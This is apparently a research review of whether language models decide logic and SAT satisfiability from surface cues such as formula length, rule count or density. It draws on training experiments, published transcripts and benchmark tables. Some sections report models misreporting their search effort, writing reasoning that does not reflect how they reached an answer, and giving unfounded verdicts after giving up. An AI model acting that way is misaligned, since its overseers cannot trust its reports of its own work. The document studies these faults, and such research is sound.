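The experiment shows that a model can pick up a surface cue from its training data even when it could represent a simple, exact method. According to György and colleagues, Guy Van den Broeck, who co-wrote the SimpleLogic study, later started with a transformer (the type of neural network behind BERT and nearly all current language models) whose parameters solved a logic problem exactly, and found that ordinary training on examples of that problem could make it inexact. György and colleagues attribute this to the standard training objective, which can steer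 a network away from an exact solution it already has.

The experiment does not show that large language models learned this cue. BERT was trained on hundreds of thousands of problems from one generator, each with a single right-or-wrong label, so counting rules reliably helped it throughout training. The logic problems in general training text come from many sources, and the relation between their length and their answers may be weak or inconsistent.

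### Whether every cue can be removed

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that removing all such features from training data is infeasible. Besides the rule count, they identify the number of facts, which works the same way, and a measure of the average number of conditions per rule. Rules with more conditions are harder to trigger, so problems with many such rules are less often provable.

The rarer the less common answer is, the larger the pool of problems needed to build a balanced set. If a majority share p of the problems with some feature are provable, the pool must be 1/(2(1 − p)) times as large as the balanced set. Among Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are provable, so the factor is about 5.5. Restricting these problems to a narrow range of average rule length raises the provable share to 97.5% and the factor to 20. Also fixing the rule count at 58 raises the share to 99.1%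 and the factor to about 56. Each added feature multiplies the number of problems needed, and nobody can list all the features in advance.

This argument applies to generating problems at random and discarding some, but other approaches take less computation. In their own SimpleLogic experiment, György and colleagues fixed the facts and rules first, then picked the query from the provable adjectives with probability one half. They did this to balance the labels, but it should also make every feature of the facts and rules alone uninformative, including the three discussed above, because the same facts and rules are equally likely to come with either answer. Cues that involve the query, such as how many rules have it as their conclusion, could still be informative.

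Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, edited problems instead of discarding them. For each training problem, they made a near-copy with the opposite answer. They made unprovable queries provable by adding a rule that completed a proof and removing another rule with the same conclusion. In Rule-Priority problems, they made provable queries unprovable by removing rules or facts until the proof failed, usually adding a harmless replacement for each one removed. Because the two versions of a problem have opposite answers but almost the same number of rules, rule count and answer are nearly uncorrelated in the combined data.

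They measured the correlation between each of ten features and the answer on their own versions of the two datasets. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the feature predicts the answer perfectly, and 0 means it has no linear relation to the answer. The table shows five of the features.

| Feature | Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | Rule-Priority with near-copies | Label-Priority with near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
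| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Number of facts | 0.12 | −0.17 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Rules per fact | −0.14 | 0.44 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Times the query appears | 0.43 | −0.07 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.13 | −0.02 |

In the Rule-Priority data, the number of rules that conclude the query predicts the answer better than the total number of rules does. This makes sense because a query that is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule can't be proved. The cue almost vanishes in the Label-Priority data, and the correlations for the number of facts and for rules per fact change sign. These differences could explain much of BERT's failure to transfer, since some cues that help on one set are useless or misleading on the other.

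Vompa and Tammet also found a cue that the original study had left in. That study had balanced the depth of unprovable problems by searching backwards from the query. However, the chains of deductions in these problems were mostly short when measured forwards from the facts, so a long chain suggested that a problem was provable. Vompa and Tammet balanced the forward depth as well.

### What happened when the cues were gone

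Vompa and Tammet trained small models from scratch, most with eight layers, on Rule-Priority problems and tested them on Label-Priority ones. In the fairest comparison, the models had the same number of training problems, with or without near-copies. Near-copies raised the accuracy of direct answers from 76.9% to 85.1% on problems within the training depths, and from 54.5% to 61.9% on deeper ones. The first gain is uncertain because there were only three training runs and it varied widely between them.

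Those models had also learned to write out derivations, even though the test asked only for the answer. Models trained only to give answers reacted very differently to near-copies. Without near-copies in the training data, four designs scored between 88% and 92% on new Rule-Priority problems. With them, three designs dropped to between 54% and 56%, and the fourth to 83%. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that depends on cues to reduce its errors has nothing left to learn from once the cues are gone. The drop suggests that these models could not easily learn the correct method from answers alone. It does not prove that the original scores came entirely from cues, since near-copies also make training harder.

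Training on written steps largely solved the problem. György and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer on Rule-Priority problems, once with only the answers and once with every forward-chaining step included. The model trained on steps got essentially all Rule-Priority problems and 99.9% of Label-Priority problems right, while the answer-only model did much worse on both. When a model writes out the steps, it only has to apply one rule at a time and can read its earlier conclusions from the text.

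Larger models trained on general text showed a similar gap. Vompa and Tammet gave the same kind of problem to several open models with about 30 billion parameters. When the models had to answer immediately, accuracy on Label-Priority problems fell to about 50% from depth 2 onwards. When Alibaba's Qwen 3 wrote out its steps, it stayed above 90% on both kinds of problem. These results suggest that findings about BERT, which could not write out its steps, may not carry over to models that reason before answering. It is unclear from the scores whether the wrong answers followed the rule count.

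### Training on satisfiability itself

Researchers who train models on satisfiability now often design their data so that models can't rely on a problem's length. Madusanka and colleagues fine-tuned language models to judge whether sets of English sentences such as "Every artist who is not a musician is a writer" can all be true together. They observed that the ratio of sentences to nouns predicts the answer to most random problems, as clause density does in 3-SAT. They therefore kept only combinations of sentence and noun counts at which 35% to 65% of random problems are satisfiable. Someone guessing from these counts alone would be right at most about 65% of the time.

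Other studies fix the length. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with two-part clauses. Every formula had exactly ten clauses, and half of the formulas were satisfiable. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) used a dataset of paired formulas designed to keep networks from learning superficial features. These precautions reflect a concern that a network will use the length cue if it can, but they do not measure how strongly it would.

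A network can represent a correct method for solving 3-SAT, as it can for SimpleLogic. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer that writes out its steps can decide 3-SAT by backtracking, although the proof allows a different network for each problem size. They then trained models on records of such searches. The models did well on formulas from new generators if the sizes were ones seen in training, but poorly on longer formulas.

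Written steps can also introduce new cues. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with about 6 million parameters on 5,000 recorded searches through 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables. At each point the model had to either assign another variable or backtrack. Separate software did the unit propagation and marked any contradiction, so the correct decision depended only on the current state of the search, not on how the search had reached it.

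The researchers then collected 28,420 pairs of situations in which two searches had reached the same state by different routes. The transformer preferred the same next action in only 71% of the pairs, so the history of the search influenced its choices. The state alone contained enough information, because a small network that saw nothing else solved 99% of the test formulas. When the researchers deleted the earlier steps from the transformer's input, it solved just 5%.

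Blocking the model's access to earlier steps during training fixed this. Its choices then agreed in every pair, and it solved 93% of the formulas when given only the current state. A milder fix, which penalised the model for treating identical states differently, failed. The model became consistent by continuing at every contradiction, so it no longer detected dead ends.

All of the test formulas had a planted solution, and the model succeeded only by finding a solution, so the experiment did not measure false claims that a formula is unsatisfiable. It did expose one way such claims could arise. When a model backtracks, it in effect judges that the current state has no solution, and Phua and colleagues point out that backtracking from a state that still has one permanently cuts off that solution. If a model makes this mistake on the only branch that contains a solution, it can search the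 rest correctly and still conclude that the formula is unsatisfiable.

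## Transcripts in which a model calls a formula unsatisfiable

The training experiments show that small models can learn to count constraints when the count predicts the answer. The claim that large commercial models rely on surface cues first came from researchers reading what the models wrote. Hazra and colleagues wanted to explain why GPT-4 did better on formulas far from the satisfiability threshold than on formulas near it. Solvers are fast on formulas far from the threshold because their heuristics exploit statistical features of the formula. The researchers argued that GPT-4 might exploit such features too, but without reasoning. For example, it might answer "unsatisfiable" simply because the prompt contained so many tokens.

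Their appendix supports this with observations about complexity rather than length. When the researchers presented formulas as lists of numbers, models often passed the task to an external solver or outlined a method without carrying it out, and they gave outlines more often as the formulas grew. When asked explicitly for a solution, GPT-4 might conclude that the problem was unsatisfiable "due to its complexity". The 2024 appendix links complexity to length, reporting that prompts grew from about 500 tokens at low density to about 1,200 at high density. GPT-4 could therefore have used length as a cue, but the appendix doesn't show that it did.

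### The published transcript

Hazra and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with one transcript. The formula has 10 variables and 49 clauses. Each clause is a list of three numbers, with a minus sign for "not", so −3, 8, 4 means ¬x3 ∨ x8 ∨ x4. The prompt asks for step-by-step work and a dictionary that gives each variable a value, or an empty dictionary if no satisfying assignment exists. The model's reply proceeds as follows:

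1. It recommends a systematic algorithm such as DPLL, but decides to attempt a "simplified analysis" instead.
2. It looks for clauses with only one part and for variables that always appear with the same sign, and reports that it can't immediately spot any. There are none to find, because every clause has three parts and every variable appears with both signs.
3. It sets x7 to true to satisfy the first clause, calls this choice arbitrary, and notes that it may have to backtrack.
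4. It stops there. It explains that the number of variables and clauses makes solving the formula by hand impractical and that it can't run a solver, then returns an empty dictionary.

The model never checks how x7 being true affects the other clauses. The reply is under 500 words, and the researchers allowed 4,096 tokens, so the model did not run out of tokens.

The 2025 version by Hazra and colleagues prints this transcript as an example of language models' behaviour, without naming the model. The 2024 version contains the same transcript and attributes the behaviour to GPT-4, which in that study was a preview release of GPT-4 Turbo. The prompt in the transcript also has older, milder wording than the researchers' standard prompt from 2025, which told models in capital letters that they must output an empty dictionary if no solution exists, and to check carefully first. The transcript is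 therefore not evidence about OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek V3, the models that the 2025 version compares with R1.

### Solving the formula by hand

The formula that GPT-4 Turbo called impractical takes a few lines to refute. x8 is a good place to start because it appears in 21 of the 49 clauses, compared with 12 for x7.

| Case | What the clauses force | Clause that fails |
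|---|---|---|
| x8 false | x8 ∨ ¬x9 ∨ x5 and x8 ∨ ¬x5 ∨ ¬x9 make x9 false; x10 ∨ x8 ∨ x9 makes x10 true; ¬x4 ∨ x8 ∨ x9 makes x4 false; x4 ∨ ¬x10 ∨ x3 makes x3 true | ¬x3 ∨ x8 ∨ x4 |
| x8 true, x1 true | ¬x1 ∨ x3 ∨ ¬x8 makes x3 true; ¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ ¬x8 makes x2 true | ¬x8 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 |
| x8 true, x1 false | x1 ∨ ¬x8 ∨ ¬x4 makes x4 false; ¬x9 ∨ x4 ∨ ¬x8 makes x9 false; x1 ∨ x3 ∨ x9 makes x3 true | ¬x3 ∨ x9 ∨ x4 |

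Only the first step needs two clauses at once. When x8 is false and x9 is true, those two clauses require x5 to be both true and false, so if x8 is false, x9 must be false too.

The three cases cover every assignment, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The proof uses only 13 of the 49 clauses. The empty dictionary was the correct output, and the model would get full credit for it under an accuracy score. In the transcript published to illustrate the shortcut, the model gave a correct answer that it had no grounds for.

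The formula's length would not have justified calling it unsatisfiable either. The formula is above the textbook threshold, where Hazra and colleagues expect the shortcut to work, but a random formula this small still has a roughly even chance of a solution.

### A satisfiable formula of the same length

A small change to the formula shows how little the model's stated reason supports its answer. When x8 is true and x1 is false, the original formula contains a second contradiction besides the one in the table: x5 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4 requires x5 to be true, while x1 ∨ ¬x5 ∨ x4 requires it to be false. Moving one minus sign in each of two clauses removes both contradictions:

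- ¬x3 ∨ x9 ∨ x4 becomes x3 ∨ x9 ∨ ¬x4.
- x1 ∨ ¬x5 ∨ x4 becomes x1 ∨ x5 ∨ ¬x4.

Setting x3, x5, x6 and x8 to true and the other six variables to false now satisfies all 49 clauses. The only other solution among the 1,024 possible assignments is the same one with x10 also true.

The new formula has the same number of variables, clauses, minus signs and characters as the original. Everything GPT-4 Turbo wrote about the original's size and complexity would apply equally to the new formula, but "no solution" would be wrong. The reason it gave therefore doesn't show that the original has no solution. The model might have replied differently to the new formula, if only because the researchers ran it at a setting that makes its output partly random.

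*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes a related test for individual steps in a model's working. A step is irrelevant if negating it leaves the answer unchanged. By this test, the only value GPT-4 Turbo assigned, "x7 is true", is probably irrelevant, because nothing later in the reply depends on it. The remarks about complexity are more likely to have mattered, because a model that considered the formula simple might have carried on. But they are reasons to stop working and have no bearing on whether a solution exists.

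### Giving up and answering "no"

GPT-4 Turbo never writes that the formula is unsatisfiable. It writes that the output "cannot be determined without the use of algorithmic assistance". It then gives two conditions for returning an empty dictionary: no satisfying assignment exists, or it can't solve the problem in this format. The prompt contained only the first condition. The model added the second, so an empty dictionary could also mean that it hadn't solved the problem. Hazra and colleagues describe a model concluding that the problem is unsatisfiable, which fits the output but not the text above it.

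Without an "undecided" option, a model that had stopped searching could only return an empty dictionary, make up an assignment or break the required format. The menu version also lacks this option, and a model returns two empty lists to report that no order suits everyone.

This ambiguity alone could produce the pattern that the charge predicts. Hazra and colleagues saw models stop at an outline more often on larger formulas. If those models then returned an empty dictionary, a scoring program would record more "unsatisfiable" answers on longer prompts because the models had more often stopped trying, even if they had no view on whether a solution existed.

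Giving up and guessing from length need different remedies. A model that gives up might answer "undecided" if the prompt offered that option, or use a solver if it had one, but a model that takes length as a sign of unsatisfiability might still answer "unsatisfiable" with both available.

GPT-4 Turbo did much better with a solver. When the researchers asked it only to translate the menu puzzles into formulas and gave those formulas to a solver, accuracy came close to 100% at every density. The model could evidently read the constraints, so its main difficulty was the search. It could still have misread clauses during a long search, which requires returning to the same clauses many times.

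A single transcript also can't show how common the behaviour is. The 2024 study tested about 6,000 formulas, but neither version counts how often a model returned an empty dictionary and cited complexity. The appendix says only that GPT-4 "might" respond this way. Overall, most models had more trouble recognising unsatisfiable formulas than satisfiable ones.

### Two wrong verdicts on a short formula

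The 2025 version also contains a clear case in which both R1 and GPT-4o wrongly call the same formula unsatisfiable. The formula has 10 variables and 30 clauses, a density of 3.0, and random formulas of that size have about 19 solutions on average. Setting x7 to true and every other variable to false satisfies this one.

Length probably doesn't explain these errors. The formula has slightly fewer clauses than the dataset average of 33, and its density is well below the threshold, so a model guessing from either figure should have answered "satisfiable".

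GPT-4o went through the clauses in order and chose values to satisfy them. It made x10 true for the first clause and x7 true for the second. Later it reached ¬x10 ∨ x5 ∨ x4 with x10 true and both x5 and x4 false, so the clause failed. It concluded that no assignment could satisfy the formula because the conflicting values were already fixed, although it had chosen those values itself. No solution has both x10 and x7 true, so after the second clause it could find a solution only by backtracking. Hazra and colleagues call its procedure a greedy search without backtracking. Unlike GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o gave an argument for its "no", but the argument was invalid because one dead end rules out only one branch of the search.

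R1 came much closer. The main steps of its search were:

1. It set x10 to false, x7 to true and x9 to false, then tried x5 true. This led to contradictions with x6 true and with x6 false, so it backtracked. In one of these branches it used an old value of x3 that backtracking should have cleared. The mistake did no harm, because x2 has to be false there whatever x3 is.
2. It switched x5 to false. The clause x9 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ x5 then forces x4 to be false as well, leaving five variables open. Of the 32 ways to fill them in, 6 satisfy the formula, including "all false".
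3. It misread ¬x10 ∨ x5 ∨ x4. R1 decided that x5 had to be true, although x10 being false had already satisfied the clause. It therefore abandoned a branch that contained six solutions.
4. It turned to assignments with x10 true. These include a solution too, with x1, x2, x3, x4, x5, x9 and x10 true and the rest false, but R1 did not find it.

R1 stopped with part of the search tree unexplored. It reasoned that every path it had tried led to a contradiction and that the formula "may be unsatisfiable". R1 would have reached the right answer if it had either read one clause correctly or completed the search.

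R1 made the opposite error on a menu puzzle, claiming to have found an order that suited everyone when none existed. Its search was also less orderly in that format. Hazra and colleagues conclude that its reasoning still depends on familiar ways of writing the problem.

### How much the models write

Hazra and colleagues found that the length of R1's output grew polynomially with the length of the prompt, while output length stayed largely the same for the other models in the 2025 version. R1 also wrote more as density rose, and still wrote a lot on over-constrained formulas. The researchers attribute this to R1 trying several strategies before settling on "unsatisfiable".

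This counts against the simplest version of the claim for R1, that it judges a formula by its length, because doing that would not take thousands of words. It is weaker evidence that R1 searches more as formulas grow. Checking one assignment against 110 clauses takes more text than checking it against 10, so output would grow with the prompt even if R1 tried the same number of assignments every time.

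The other models fit the claim of guessing from surface cues better, because the length of their output barely changes as formulas grow. If a model writes about as much for 110 clauses as for 10, it does less work on each clause. But a model that gives up on long formulas would also produce output like this, so we can't tell from length whether a model gave up or guessed.

In the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the most near the threshold and less on either side, while the models compared with it showed no such rise. A model that recognised dense formulas and gave up early could produce this curve, and so could one that was searching, since a solver's effort also peaks near the threshold.

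Zhang and colleagues asked twelve models how much searching they had done. Their prompt told the models to solve each formula step by step, then report only the verdict, the number of decision points and the number of backtracks. They used 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities. The models' reported counts mostly stayed low or fluctuated without a pattern, whereas a real solver's counts peak near the threshold. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a pronounced increase, and its verdicts did not follow the actual change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the counts do not reflect a real backtracking process. A model could also search and then miscount its steps, but in either case its report is not reliable evidence that it searched.

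### Whether written working reveals the cause of an answer

When GPT-4 Turbo writes that a formula is too complex, it may have returned the empty dictionary for another reason. A model may also respond to a prompt's length without mentioning it. Researchers study this problem by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model follows it and says so. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises several such experiments, in which models frequently based their answers on the hint without mentioning it. A prompt's length could influence a model in the same way, and reading transcripts would not reveal it.

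*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's silence about a hint may just be incomplete reporting. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint rose sharply for hints attributed to a professor but hardly at all for some other kinds. They argue that random variation in honesty would have raised the figures similarly for all kinds of hint. The result is tentative because the automated judge they used to detect mentions of hints had a precision of only 36%. If they are right, repeating a prompt many times might reveal a reliance on length that a single transcript leaves out.

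R1's written reasoning may deserve more trust than GPT-4 Turbo's. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful about hints than comparable models without reasoning training. That study used only one multiple-choice test and one type of hint, which relied on models' tendency to agree with the user.

A model's working can also be misleading if the model settled on an answer before writing most of it. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports that, across three benchmarks, most of the working came after the answer was already recoverable. However, when forced to answer at that point, the model failed on nearly half of these problems. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), by contrast, stopped two small Qwen models after each step of their working on arithmetic word problems and found that the answer developed gradually. Accuracy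 was 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% for the full working.

The difficulty of the task may explain much of this difference. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS on multiple-choice questions in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activations, and ran it throughout the working. A separate language model read the same text and judged whether it had revealed an answer. The working is probably contributing to the answer if the probe improves at the same rate as this second model, but much of it is for show if the probe is accurate long before the second model is.

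On questions that mainly tested recall, the probe could often predict R1's answer almost from the start. The average gap between the two rates of improvement was 0.417 on these questions, but only 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. Backtracking and similar changes seemed mostly genuine. On the recall questions, they occurred in 2.0% of steps when the probe was highly confident throughout and in 4.5% otherwise. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link in timing between these moments and shifts in the model's confidence.

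Searching for a satisfying assignment takes many steps, so these findings give some reason to think that R1's written backtracking on formulas helps determine its verdict. But a model that judged formulas by their length would reach its verdict early, as on a recall question, and could then write out a search that had no effect on it. Boppana and colleagues did not test logic formulas, so their results don't show whether R1 does this. The written search does seem to have affected R1's wrong verdict on the 30-clause formula. R1 misread one clause and therefore abandoned a branch with six solutions, which helps explain the error in a way that the formula's length does not.

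## Answer bias on random formulas

A test on thousands of formulas can show how often a model calls solvable problems impossible, which a single transcript can't. Accuracy alone is a poor measure because most sparse random formulas are satisfiable and most dense ones are not, so a model could score well by judging density alone. Comparing how often a model answers "unsatisfiable" on each kind of formula is more informative. The table shows the results that five simple ways of answering would produce, where "sparse" means below the threshold and "dense" above it.

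| Way of answering | Sparse, satisfiable | Sparse, unsatisfiable | Dense, satisfiable | Dense, unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the formula | right | right | right | right |
| Always "satisfiable" | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Always "unsatisfiable" | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Guess from density | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Try a few assignments, then answer "unsatisfiable" | mostly right | right | mostly wrong | right |

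If a model judges satisfiability by density, it should answer "unsatisfiable" more often as density rises, even for formulas that have a solution. Dense satisfiable formulas are the natural test of this, but random samples contain very few of them. Errors on these formulas also don't show whether the model guessed from density or gave up searching for a solution, since both tend to produce a wrong "unsatisfiable". Sparse unsatisfiable formulas can separate the two, because a model that guesses from density will call them satisfiable, while one that gives up searching will answer "unsatisfiable" and be correct.

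### Small formulas

Hazra and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and R1 on random formulas with at most 10 variables and 110 clauses. In the search version of the menu puzzles, the models did well at low and high densities and worse near the threshold, where all except R1 fell to about 10% accuracy. R1 did better near the threshold than the others did away from it. Accuracy followed a similar curve in the decision version, and it also dipped near the threshold when the formulas were given as lists of numbers. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not help near the threshold.

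The recovery at high density shows that "unsatisfiable" answers became much more common as density rose, as we would expect if the charge is true. Dense formulas usually have no solution, so a model can do well on them only by returning the empty lists that mean "no solution". A model that always proposed an order would do well on sparse formulas, which have many solutions, but would score close to zero on dense ones. The models can't have returned empty lists often near the threshold, where half of the formulas are unsatisfiable. A score of 10% there means that a model returned them for at most a fifth of the unsatisfiable formulas.

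A limited search would produce the same rise, because dense formulas of this size are easy to refute. With ten variables, each variable appears in about three clauses in ten, and guessing its value shortens about half of those to two parts. One guess therefore creates 16 or 17 short clauses on the nine remaining variables in a formula with 110 clauses, but only six or seven in a formula with 43. Short clauses quickly force further values, so a search of a dense formula reaches a contradiction after very few guesses.

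Hazra and colleagues also compared accuracy on satisfiable formulas with the share of assignments that satisfy them, which is one half for the menu puzzle. Every model except R1 did better on formulas with a larger share, while R1's accuracy stayed about the same. Guessing from density would produce the other models' pattern, since dense formulas tend to have few solutions, but so would trial and error. Ten random assignments would almost always include a solution to the menu puzzle. They would include one about 17% of the time for a formula with 19 solutions among 1,024 assignments, and about 1% of the time for a formula with only one.

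These curves can't settle the question, because a wrong order and a false claim of impossibility both count as failures. They also combine formulas from both easy regions, one sparse and one dense. The dataset contains dense satisfiable formulas, so the rate of false impossibility claims at each density could be calculated from the same outputs, but the published curves don't show it.

Hazra and colleagues made a confusion matrix for each model on the decision version of the menu puzzles. These matrices help show answer bias because they count each verdict separately for satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems. Every model except R1 had trouble recognising unsatisfiable formulas. Their typical error was therefore to claim that a solution existed when it did not, which is the opposite of wrongly calling a problem unsatisfiable.

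This seems to conflict with the high accuracy on dense formulas, nearly all of which are unsatisfiable. Both findings can hold if the models recognised many dense unsatisfiable formulas but missed most of those nearer the threshold. The matrices combine all densities, so they can't confirm this. They rule out a general bias towards "unsatisfiable" in these models, but not a density cue that affects answers only on very dense formulas.

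### Larger formulas

Zhang and colleagues used much larger formulas. In their first experiment, in which models also reported how much they had searched, the formulas had 75 variables and densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Over that range, the true answer changes from almost always "satisfiable" to almost always "unsatisfiable".

Most of the twelve models answered "satisfiable" throughout. Their accuracy was close to 100% at a density of 3.5 and fell towards zero at 5.0 and above, which matches the "always satisfiable" row of the table. The formulas had between about 260 and 410 clauses, so even the shortest was more than twice as long as any that Hazra and colleagues used. A model that treated length as a sign of unsatisfiability would have called most of them unsatisfiable.

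Some models were exceptions. GPT-5's share of "satisfiable" answers fell as density rose, but later and more gradually than the true share. OpenAI's o1, an earlier reasoning model, answered "unsatisfiable" more often than the other better-performing models and stayed well above most models at high density. DeepSeek's reasoning model and GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly classified some of the unsatisfiable formulas.

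At a density of 3.5, every formula in the sample was satisfiable, so any "unsatisfiable" answer there was a false impossibility claim. The paper is inconsistent about which models made such claims. It lists o1 as the only exception to high accuracy at this density. For recall, the share of satisfiable formulas that a model identifies, it lists GPT-5, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek's reasoning model as the exceptions instead. Accuracy and recall are the same number when every formula is satisfiable, so the two descriptions can't both be right. A bias towards "unsatisfiable" would explain both a low score for o1 at 3.5 and its good scores at high density.

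GPT-5's curve is harder to interpret because a model could produce a gradual change like this either by guessing from density or by searching and sometimes failing. Satisfiable formulas at high density could help separate these explanations, but the samples at densities 5.0 and 5.5 contained hardly any.

For the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues generated sparse formulas with densities from 3.5 to 4.0, discarded the satisfiable ones, and kept 70 at each of thirteen sizes from 5 to 140 variables. The models recognised fewer formulas as unsatisfiable at larger sizes, with a sharp drop starting at 25 variables. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than the rest, but their accuracy also declined. General-purpose models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku failed on nearly all the larger formulas.

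These results are strong evidence that the models did not treat raw length as a cue for "unsatisfiable". The smallest formulas had about 20 clauses, and the largest, which only o1 attempted, had about 500. If greater length had made the models more likely to answer "unsatisfiable", they would have become more accurate as the formulas grew.

A density cue is harder to exclude, because it would make a model call sparse formulas satisfiable at every size. It can't be the whole explanation for the reasoning models, which recognised most of the smallest unsatisfiable formulas. They seem to have solved those, then lost the ability as the search grew longer, and answered "satisfiable" more often when they failed. (Zhang and colleagues' third experiment used matched pairs, which test this more directly.)

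### Asking for a proof

The bias towards "satisfiable" also depends on the prompt. Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, tested five open models on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. They focused on each model's "frontier", the difficulty levels where it got 30% to 90% of answers right. A "satisfiable" answer counted as correct only if the model also gave a valid assignment.

At its frontier, Meta's Llama3-70B was right on 52.6% of satisfiable formulas and only 15.9% of unsatisfiable ones. It called the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable in 80% of its replies. Llama3-8B and OLMo2-13B often made the same mistake, whereas Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B solved nearly all of the unsatisfiable formulas. Model size doesn't explain this difference, because Llama3-70B has several times as many parameters as either Qwen model.

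Sourav and Balwani then labelled each sentence of the models' working by its function. When a model wrongly answered "satisfiable", it had spent less of its working looking for contradictions and more checking candidate assignments. Llama3-70B made this error more often when told in the prompt that an overseer would check whether its reasoning looked careful.

The researchers tried two new prompts on 52 of Llama3-70B's false "satisfiable" answers. Telling the model that its previous answer might be wrong and asking it to try again corrected 6. Telling it to split the problem into cases, follow the forced values and look for contradictions corrected 44. With the second prompt, overall accuracy on the unsatisfiable formulas in this test rose from 13.3% to 85.0%.

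Some of that gain may have come from a hint in the prompt rather than from better reasoning. The successful prompt said that the formula might be unsatisfiable and told the model to try to prove it. Every formula in the test was unsatisfiable, so a model that just took the hint would have improved as much. The share of sentences spent looking for contradictions did rise, from 6.6% to 11.0%, so the model's written reasoning changed as well as its verdicts. But the researchers checked only the verdicts on these formulas, not whether the arguments proved them. Testing the same prompt on satisfiable formulas would show whether it also makes the model wrongly call them unsatisfiable.

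### Why the results on dense formulas differ

Most models that Hazra and colleagues tested did well on dense formulas, while most that Zhang and colleagues tested scored close to zero. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

First, "dense" covers different ranges in the two studies. Hazra and colleagues tested densities up to 11, twice the maximum of 5.5 in Zhang and colleagues' larger formulas. At 5.5, a ten-variable formula still has a substantial chance of a solution and lies in the region where Hazra and colleagues' models struggled. A model that guessed "unsatisfiable" only at densities of 8 or more would do well on the densest small formulas and call all of the larger ones satisfiable. The two studies therefore don't rule out a density cue, although they make a cue based on length alone unlikely.

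Formula size probably matters more. With 75 variables and a density of 5.5, guessing one variable's value creates about eight short clauses spread over the other 74 variables, and these force few other values. Refuting such a formula takes far more steps than refuting a dense formula with ten variables. The decline from 25 variables in Zhang and colleagues' second experiment supports this explanation, because size changed while the prompt, models and density range stayed the same.

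The answer format can also raise scores on dense formulas. In the search version of Hazra and colleagues' task, a model that gave up and returned nothing got credit whenever the formula was unsatisfiable, as happened in the GPT-4 Turbo transcript. Zhang and colleagues asked for the word "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", so an empty reply could not count as an answer. But the decision version of the menu puzzles also required a yes or no and gave a similar curve, so empty outputs can't explain the whole difference.

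The difference between search and decision explains even less. In a search task, a model loses credit if it correctly says "satisfiable" but gives an invalid assignment. This lowers scores on sparse formulas and near the threshold, but it hardly affects dense formulas, because few of them have a solution.

The studies also used different models, though both included DeepSeek reasoning models. R1 was the best model on the small formulas and recognised unsatisfiable ones well, while DeepSeek's reasoning model was much less reliable on formulas with 75 variables. If the two models are the same or similar versions, this again points to formula size as the cause.

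Finally, the prompts may have encouraged different answers. Hazra and colleagues' standard prompt for formulas written as numbers used capitals to emphasize what to do when no solution exists. Zhang and colleagues told the models to report only their results, so a model without hidden reasoning could not have written out a search if it obeyed. Llama3-70B's response to the proof prompt shows that wording can change many verdicts.

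Differences in formula size, density range and prompt wording could together explain the disagreement, but neither study varied all three. A direct test would run the same models on formulas with 10 to 75 variables at densities up to 11, use both prompts, and include satisfiable formulas at every density.

### Verdicts on longer puzzles

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct check of the length cue because it reports results by both length and true answer. It used a language model to turn 2,100 formulas into short stories with conditions, such as which musicians perform in which genres. The puzzles have between 4 and 50 clauses. The tested models had to reason step by step without tools and end with a verdict.

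The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model got wrong. Most errors on satisfiable puzzles are false claims that the puzzle is impossible, although some may be replies with no valid verdict.

| Model | Satisfiable, 4–19 clauses | Satisfiable, 20–30 | Satisfiable, 31–50 | Unsatisfiable, 4–19 clauses | Unsatisfiable, 20–30 | Unsatisfiable, 31–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 17.6 | 18.9 | 45.7 | 72.9 | 81.1 |
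| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.6 | 21.9 | 17.5 | 6.2 | 36.7 | 57.9 |
| o4-mini | 3.0 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.4 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.2 | 12.4 | 28.6 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Average of 22 models | 17.6 | 27.5 | 32.7 | 29.9 | 54.4 | 60.7 |

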